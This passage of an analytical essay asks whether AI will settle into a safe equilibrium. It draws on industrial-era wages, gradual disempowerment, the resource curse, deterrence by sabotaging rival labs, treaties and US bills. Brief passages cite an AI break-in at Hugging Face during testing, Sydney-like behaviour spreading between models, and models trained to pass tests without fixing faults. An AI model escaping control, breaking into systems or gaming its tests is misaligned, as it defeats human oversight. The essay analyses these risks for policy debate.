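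Even a feedback loop that met all these standards couldn't test an AI in a situation where it could really defeat humanity. But if developers had correctly predicted the behavior of five generations in a row and found every planted fault, the first dangerous model would pose a much smaller risk than Yudkowsky and Soares describe. As of December 2026, developers have shown that they can catch many faults and fix some, but not that they can predict which faults the next model will have.

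## Would a stable outcome be a good one for people?

Even if defenders keep up with attackers and no AI ever seizes power by force, the equilibrium view still depends on the stable outcome being good for people. Some earlier technologies became stable while the people living with them were worse off, sometimes for generations.

### Sixty years of slow wages

Britain's Industrial Revolution eventually made nearly everyone richer, but most workers waited decades for much of the gain. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by only 12 percent. Profits grew from about 20 percent of national income to over 40 percent. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the workers' poverty in 1845, just as the period of slow wage growth was ending. From 1840 to 1900, output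 per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

Allen thinks the delay in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners saved much of the profit and built more factories, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output. People who started work in 1780 and died before 1840 did not benefit from that rise.

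Historians dispute the figures. Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the rise in output per worker at about 39 percent. He notes two other estimates of the rise in real wages, 35 and 46.5 percent, but sees no good reason to prefer them. He also finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed. Wages could keep up with the value of workers' output and still buy little more, because workers made cotton cloth, whose price was falling fast, but spent most of their money on food and rent. In his account, profits grew at the expense of landlords, and wages rose slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly while the population grew quickly.

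Crafts argues that early industrial Britain is a poor example of machines taking income from workers, and he tells economists to look elsewhere for one. But even by his figures, the average worker in 1820 could buy only about 12 percent more than the average worker in 1770.

Some workers did far worse than the average. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, study the cotton industry in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Machines transformed spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work around 1700 and 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn created huge demand for weavers, who worked at home on handlooms and earned good money. Then factories began to install power looms.

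| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly earnings | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly wage | 121 pence | 124 pence |

A weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, even though weaving seemed to be flourishing if judged by the number of jobs. Power looms can't fully explain the fall, because factories still employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and pay had been falling since about 1800. The earlier high wages had also attracted many people to weaving, which was easy to learn.

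### Why workers eventually shared the gains

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only under certain conditions. An employer decides what to pay based on how much one more worker would add, which can be very different from the average output per worker. If ten people run a warehouse full of robots, each moves a huge number of boxes, but an eleventh person might add nothing. Wages rise when technology also creates new tasks that need people, or when other industries grow and hire.

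Workers also need enough power to demand a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to ask for political reform, and the authorities broke up the crowd by force. That same year, the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labor. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need workers.

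The dates fit the argument about new tasks better than the argument about bargaining power. Real wages were rising by the 1840s, but most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Bargaining power may have sustained the wage gains more than it started them. It still matters for AI, because a technology that did every task would remove both new tasks for workers and their bargaining power. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help to direct, automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected.

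### Was farming a mistake?

Farming may have left people worse off for much longer than sixty years. The biologist Jared Diamond argued in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987) that most people became worse off when they gave up hunting and gathering. In Greece and Turkey, men's average height fell from 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice ages to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150, skeletons show four times as much anemia as before, and life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19. Diamond also blamed farming for class divisions, because it produced stores of grain that rulers could seize.

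Later research supports a weaker version of the claim about health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites 14 analyses from several continents that found people getting shorter, but also notes places where they didn't. Height depends on genes as well as food, and many early European farmers descended from migrants, so Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) compared the skeletons of 167 prehistoric Europeans with their DNA. Relative to earlier people, the first farmers were 3.8 centimeters shorter than their genes predicted. When the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimeters, which could be chance. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) found that growth in central and southeastern Europe recovered gradually over 6,000 years. Foragers also had short lives, with a life expectancy of 20 to 40 years according to *The evolution of health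 inequalities in the western world*.

The claim about class has held up less well. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) used house sizes to estimate inequality and found no clear increase in the first 2,000 years after farming became common. Farming made great inequality possible, but people could still build more equal societies.

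Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* replies that Diamond neglects population growth. Farming greatly increased how much food an hour's work could produce. But well-fed people had more surviving children, and the population grew until there was little extra food for each person. Whether farming was a mistake overall depends partly on how much we value the billions of people who are alive because of it.

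Diamond's explanation of why farming spread is the part most relevant to AI. Farmers had more children than foragers, and "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter". Farming bands took the land of bands that refused to farm. Farming could therefore spread and last even where it made individuals less healthy.

### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push people into relying on AI in much the same way. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a violent takeover, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Nobody has seen one that could, so this protection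 is easy to overlook.

Their argument starts with the economy. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labor, and most people rely on wages to buy things. AI can be copied without years of schooling, and employers don't pay social security contributions for it. Firms that let AI do the work, and later make the decisions, would undercut firms that kept people in charge. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, making employers even more dependent on AI. As less money went to workers, businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

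People might still live well. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might be almost free.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff their offices. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that worries they might has a reason to avoid provoking protests. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its people. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised politicians on which to pass.

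Culture has had a similar safeguard, because only people could spread ideas. A belief that ruined every community that held it tended to disappear with those communities. AI can write stories and arguments and pass them to other AIs, so a harmful idea could outlast its human believers. A mild early example is "Sydney", the moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that those accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

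We normally expect these systems to correct one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and send everyone a check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government for income just as the government stopped depending on them for tax revenue. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

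This account of the incentives is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the loss would be complete or permanent. Competing firms have to cut costs within the law, and countries have banned profitable practices such as child labor. Rivalry between countries is harder to restrain because no government stands above them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts in which people gradually lose influence for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment might bring down a government or cause a financial crash that stopped companies from building more AI. That could give people a chance to change course, though it could also bring to power a leader who makes things worse.

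### AI income and oil income

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Countries that depend on oil or minerals often have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that taxes its people's work gains from keeping them educated and healthy, while one that sells oil can get rich without doing either. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken the incentive for companies and governments to invest in people even more than oil does, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it and guard the wells.

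But oil income doesn't determine how people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Norway did better still, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen.

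Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already quite democratic did not. Oman's ruler built schools and clinics partly because he feared a revolt, and AI surveillance might remove that fear.

This is thin evidence that democracy is the best protection. Norway differs from poor oil states in many ways, so comparing a few countries can't prove that its institutions made the difference. The argument also depends on AI being able to do every job while still obeying a handful of owners. If AI doesn't obey them, the owners will lose their power too.

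### What could protect people's incomes?

Comparative advantage can keep people in work, because even an AI that does their jobs better may be more valuable doing something else. But nobody will pay a person more for a job than it would cost to have an AI do it.

Suppose a bookkeeper prepares four tax returns a day and needs $40 a day to live. While chips are scarce, a drug company might pay $30 for the computing time that one return takes. A return prepared by AI would then cost at least $30, so the bookkeeper could earn up to $120 a day. If companies build so many chips that the price falls to $2, she can earn at most $8. She still has a comparative advantage and can still find work, but she can't live on it unless the price is at least $10 a return. Cheap AI would lower some of her bills, such as legal advice, but data centers would compete for the land used to grow her food and the energy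 used to heat her home.

People may also prefer human work for its own sake. Computers have beaten the best chess players for about 20 years, but fans still follow human champions. Parents may want human teachers even if an AI explains fractions better. Drago and Laine reply that wanting a human teacher isn't enough, because somebody must also have the money and a reason to fund the school.

Total pay depends on the size of the economy as well as labor's share of it, so wages could rise despite a large drop in that share, but only if growth were extraordinary. Suppose today's economy is 100 and labor's share falls from 60 percent to 10. If the economy grew tenfold, total pay would rise from 60 to 100. If the economy only doubled, total pay would fall to 20.

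Ownership could protect people better than wages, because shareholders gain when companies spend less on labor. But it would protect relatively few people at present, since the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. A public fund like Norway's could spread ownership more widely. It would also partly address Kulveit and colleagues' worry about government checks, because a legal claim to a fund is harder to cancel than a payment in the yearly budget. But a government that no longer needed its people could still change the law.

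The remaining protection would be the vote. States can take good care of people who no longer work, as they do with many retired people, partly because retired people vote in large numbers. But today's workers pay for pensions and expect to collect their own. If hardly anyone worked, voters would have to secure that care without a large workforce that funds it and expects to benefit later. People in democracies do at least have one advantage over the handloom weavers, who lost their income before they got the vote.

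### Work and income so far

AI hasn't caused mass unemployment so far. But the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it will hurt the labor market, and that the remaining question is how much. If companies become more cautious, consumers may spend less, which would slow growth and make companies more cautious still.

It is hard to measure how many jobs AI has already eliminated. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway, while layoff counts miss people who were never hired. Building data centers creates jobs, but the construction jobs end when the building is finished, and a graphic designer who loses her job can't easily become an electrician.

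AI's effect on output is easier to see, though the headline figures can mislead. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But much of the equipment is imported, which adds nothing to American output. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) estimated that AI investment and extra spending by people whose technology shares had risen probably accounted for a third of growth toward the end of 2025.

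Both figures measure spending, either on building AI or by shareholders who feel richer, so they don't show whether AI makes workers more productive. The analysts also warned that the economy would be vulnerable if investors lost confidence in AI and cut their spending.

The lack of mass unemployment so far is evidence against predictions that AI would have destroyed most jobs by now. It doesn't show what would happen with AI that could do nearly all work, because nobody has used such a system yet. Pay can also fall while unemployment stays low, as it did for the weavers.

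Rising wages wouldn't show that the eventual outcome will be good for people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path, based on simulations by other economists, in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If AI does nine-tenths of an engineer's work, she may finish ten projects in the time that one used to take, so she becomes more valuable. Once AI can do the last tenth too, her employer no longer needs her. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both expect good wages for several years.

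Better evidence would come from pay in the jobs that AI does well, labor's share of national income, and the sources of government revenue. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies supplied that large a share while income from work shrank, governments would be starting to depend on AI as Norway depends on oil, and few of them have institutions as strong as Norway's.

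## Does a balance come by itself, or does it have to be built?

Many earlier technologies balanced out because people were frightened and acted on it. Chemists who worried about the ozone layer prompted the ban on CFCs, and passengers' fear of crashes gave airlines a reason to make flying safer. This is a problem for the equilibrium view when people use it as advice rather than as a forecast, as they often do. They say nobody needs to be frightened or do anything drastic because AI will balance out as earlier technologies did.

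Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance if nobody acts, and a 2 percent chance if worried people build defenses. A forecaster who expects them to act will say 2 percent. If everyone then relaxes and cancels the defenses, the chance goes back up to 10 percent.

Believers in the equilibrium view can reasonably reply that worry is part of how societies adjust, so their forecast already assumes that some people will worry. That defends the forecast, but it doesn't justify telling people to stop worrying. If a doctor expects a patient to recover because the patient is taking pills, that is no reason for the patient to stop taking them.

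When people prepare for a danger and little goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the preparation was necessary. In the 1990s, programmers realized that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded the danger had never been real. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so some of the money was probably wasted, but we can't test what would have happened without the repairs.

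Worry about AI has already changed American politics. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, then changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on an AI bill in September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in November's elections told NBC that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

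It has produced much less law. Eleven AI bills got through a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that month that includes safety checks by outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes.

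Worried people can also choose bad remedies. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of software for encryption, the technology that later made online banking and shopping safe. So the choice of remedy matters, and people disagree about four main ones.

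### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should rely on it more than on nonproliferation, which means restricting access to dangerous capabilities. Nonproliferation might mean forbidding companies to publish a model that can break into computers, while resilience would mean helping hospitals fix security flaws in their computers before criminals get such a model.

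Kapoor and Narayanan are answering Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of slow economic change but not their view of the dangers. Thompson argues that AI develops abilities even its makers don't foresee, and that this can justify "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan offer three criteria for what makes an intervention extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, rather than harm that has happened.
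- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these three criteria a rule meets, the stronger its justification should be. An emergency order against publishing open-weight models would meet all three. A law that fined a company for a break-in by its own AI agents would meet none, because the harm would already have happened, the company would be responsible and a legislature would have voted for the law. The criteria are therefore a better argument against strict rules on misuse than against strict rules on loss of control.

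Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that nonproliferation would work. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. Even then, a discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy, and a society that had neglected its other defenses would suffer more.

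As in their earlier essay, they want to block attacks at the point of arrival. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay experts to find flaws in the software of schools and power companies. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The biggest weakness of this plan is that it needs many organizations to act well, as its authors admit. They write that resilience is not automatic, that American government has become bad at ordinary policymaking, and that its record on resilience is underwhelming. If a government can't make society resilient in time, it helps little that resilience would have worked better than a ban. Resilience also can't help if the first disaster kills nearly everyone.

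Thompson's view is strongest where society can't prepare quickly, as in biology. The two policies can also work together, since restricting a model gives defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan accept mild versions of this, such as testing models before release.

### Speeding up defense

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that inventors and investors deliberately speed up technologies that protect people. The strategy, called defensive acceleration or "d/acc", favors things like air filters, faster vaccines and software that is much harder to break into. It appeals to people who distrust both AI companies and governments, because anyone can start work on a better air filter without waiting for a treaty.

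The main objection is that whether a technology favors defense depends on who has it and what else they can do. Between two rival countries, there are also two balances to consider, one with each country as the attacker.

Suppose Northland has to spend $3 on attack for every $1 that Southland spends on defense. The balance is 3:1, which favors the defender. But Northland is flat and exposed, so when Southland attacks, Northland has to spend $6 on defense for every $1 Southland spends on attack. That balance is 1:6, which favors the attacker.

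For Northland, defense is expensive and attack is only half as expensive. Southland has the advantage in both, but its advantage is six to one when it attacks and only three to one when it defends. Both countries therefore get more for their money from attack. Multiplying the two ratios gives the same answer:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means that both sides lean toward attack, even though one balance favors defense. If a new technology improves Southland's defense from 3:1 to 5:1, the result is 5/6, so both still lean toward attack. If it instead lowers the cost of Northland's defense enough to move 1:6 to 1:1, the result is 3, and both lean toward defense. The same inventive effort can calm the rivalry or hardly affect it, depending on whose defense it improves.

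This calculation compares costs and doesn't show that either country wants a war. It also matters much less for crime and terrorism, where everyone knows who the attacker is. A hospital with secure computers doesn't threaten anybody, but even protection against disease could help an attacker, because a country with excellent vaccines and air filters has less to fear from a germ it releases itself.

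Besides defense, Buterin suggested in 2025 making people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it does. In case liability wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time.

### Deterrence between states

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came to see that very good defenses could make war more likely. A country that could shoot down every enemy missile could strike first without fear of retaliation. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited missile defenses, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

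In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose something similar for AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival get far ahead, because a rival that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other countries therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that threat should deter any country from trying to get far ahead. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM.

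A country might begin by spying on a rival's laboratory, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly attack the power supply of its data centers, and bomb the data centers only as a last resort. The target can't easily protect itself. Building a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

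Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, but they don't expect it to stay stable without deliberate effort. Countries would have to say clearly what they would attack and why, put data centers far from cities, and let inspectors check that an ordinary chatbot service isn't a cover for something more dangerous. The standoff should give countries time to make such arrangements rather than last for decades.

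The plan depends on countries noticing a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that does AI research and speeds it up tenfold. If a rival then took two months to discover this, confirm it and decide to act, the project would already have made 20 months of normal progress. A dangerous AI project is also harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion, because no obvious line separates a useful product from a bid for supremacy. Governments might therefore attack too late out of caution, or attack a harmless project out of nervousness.

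Deterrence would also do little if the great powers advanced at the same pace. None would have a reason to attack, but each could still lose control of its own AI. As with nuclear deterrence, a mistake could make it fail, and nuclear powers could end up bombing each other's property.

### Halting or licensing AI

MIRI wants countries to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. In late 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Countries would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI.

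Hendrycks and colleagues object that armies want the abilities such a treaty would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on. MIRI's plan includes verification, but verification gets harder as AI takes fewer chips to train. If an AI takes 10,000 chips to train today and that number falls to a quarter each year, about ten chips will be enough in five years. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well as computers, and research is much harder to inspect.

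Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also want a ban. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian countries must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He would rather slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he proposed several legal limits, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

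If inspectors could verify a treaty that included China, Amodei's worry about authoritarian countries would be much weaker. The deeper disagreement is over his belief that AI can be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, so it is a mistake to ask for the odds of disaster as if the outcome were a dice roll. Zvi replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. People's choices can matter a great deal and the risk could still be too high however carefully they build AI, just as some operations are too dangerous for even the most skilled surgeon.

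*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals by members of Congress to regulate the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
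| Main condition | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | The regulator could require them | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer. It could let the regulator ban fully automated AI research and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. According to the sponsors' statement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would also include fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

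But most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher before then. If the danger from AI doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold in those 18 months.

A licensing law's strength also depends on the people who enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier plan that relied on CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. If the center can't keep up with new models, it will either delay all of them or approve some it hasn't properly examined. The institute thinks the government could perhaps test models faster and more independently than private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories.

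Lawmakers can also misjudge what they are regulating. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in started in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

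### Could safety measures make the disaster bigger?

In the 2024 philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that efforts to make AI safe might do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because she would break a few bones instead of dying.

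The argument about AI has four premises:

- AI will fail at some point, where "failure" means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose AI's power doubles every year from a starting value of 1, and a failure does damage equal to the AI's power at that time. Without safety measures it fails after two years and does 4 units of damage, while with them it fails after five years and does 32. So if failure is certain, the measures make the first failure eight times as damaging.

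The second premise is fairly plausible. Three of the 12 speakers in *Why They Disagree* also argued that a more capable AI can do more damage when it fails. It is much more doubtful that failure is certain. If safety measures give AI a good chance of never failing, they can be worthwhile even though a late failure would be terrible. In this example, they reduce the expected damage if they bring the chance of failure below 4/32, or 12.5 percent.

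Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve enough, because it depends on fallible people to write the rules and the code. It also requires precision, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage. Their most interesting reply is to people who expect AI's protective abilities to balance its harmful ones. Even if the two stay equal on average, one will sometimes get ahead of the other. If Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, a brief lapse by Superman does more damage the later it comes. This is a serious problem for the view that AI will balance out, because a balance that holds on average can still fail, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

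The argument is weaker where it focuses on the first failure. An AI company can be back at work two weeks after a failure, whereas a climber with a broken leg stops climbing. If AI without safety measures failed every year from the second to the fifth, the total damage would be 60 (4 + 8 + 16 + 32), compared with 32 for the single late failure.

The paper considers a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI is less predictable, and that the loss of the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. This could happen, but only if people learn from an early disaster quickly enough to prevent a later one, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt elsewhere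 in the paper.

They also offer the climber only two choices, chalk or no chalk. She could climb down, which is roughly what MIRI recommends.

The paper describes a real danger, but it doesn't show that AI safety is harmful in general. Some measures work like a climber's chalk. For example, training a model to pass its tests without fixing the underlying fault encourages its makers to trust it with more. Other measures are more like the paper's example of handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber avoid a fall and let her slow herself if she does fall. Backups and air filters work when everything else has failed, and the paper's argument applies to ordinary protection of this kind only if it encourages people to build more powerful AI sooner.

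### What makes sense under either view?

People can act before they know whether AI will balance out, because some measures would be worth taking either way.

Independent audits, public reports of accidents and legal protection for safety researchers are the clearest examples. They speed up the repairs that the equilibrium view predicts if that view is right, and give people a better chance of finding out in time if it is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan say that supporters of both views accept such measures. Saxena reports that large AI developers and safety advocates both favor disclosure and outside audits, but they disagree about whether audits should be compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other groups in September to ask the Senate for mandatory audits and government safety standards. The groups asking for mandatory audits have the better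 argument, since companies with something to hide are the most likely to refuse a voluntary one.

Protection against diseases also makes sense under either view, because pandemics occur naturally. The White House's $65 billion pandemic plan from 2021 would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of another pandemic as costly as Covid by half a percentage point. Securing the computers of hospitals and power companies makes sense under either view too, because criminals already attack them.

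Governments can also prepare to stop AI without stopping it now. They could register large chip clusters and regularly test shutdown systems, which would cost far less than a halt and make one possible if the evidence got worse. Hendrycks and MIRI want very different things, but both need to know where the chips are. Kapoor and Narayanan would warn that emergency powers tend to grow. Congress could reduce that risk by making the powers expire unless renewed and by letting companies challenge orders in court.

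Whether other measures make sense depends on how likely AI is to balance out. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up enormous benefits if AI was going to balance out, and releasing every model without restriction would be reckless if it wasn't. Sabotaging a rival's data centers could start a war over an AI that would have done no harm.
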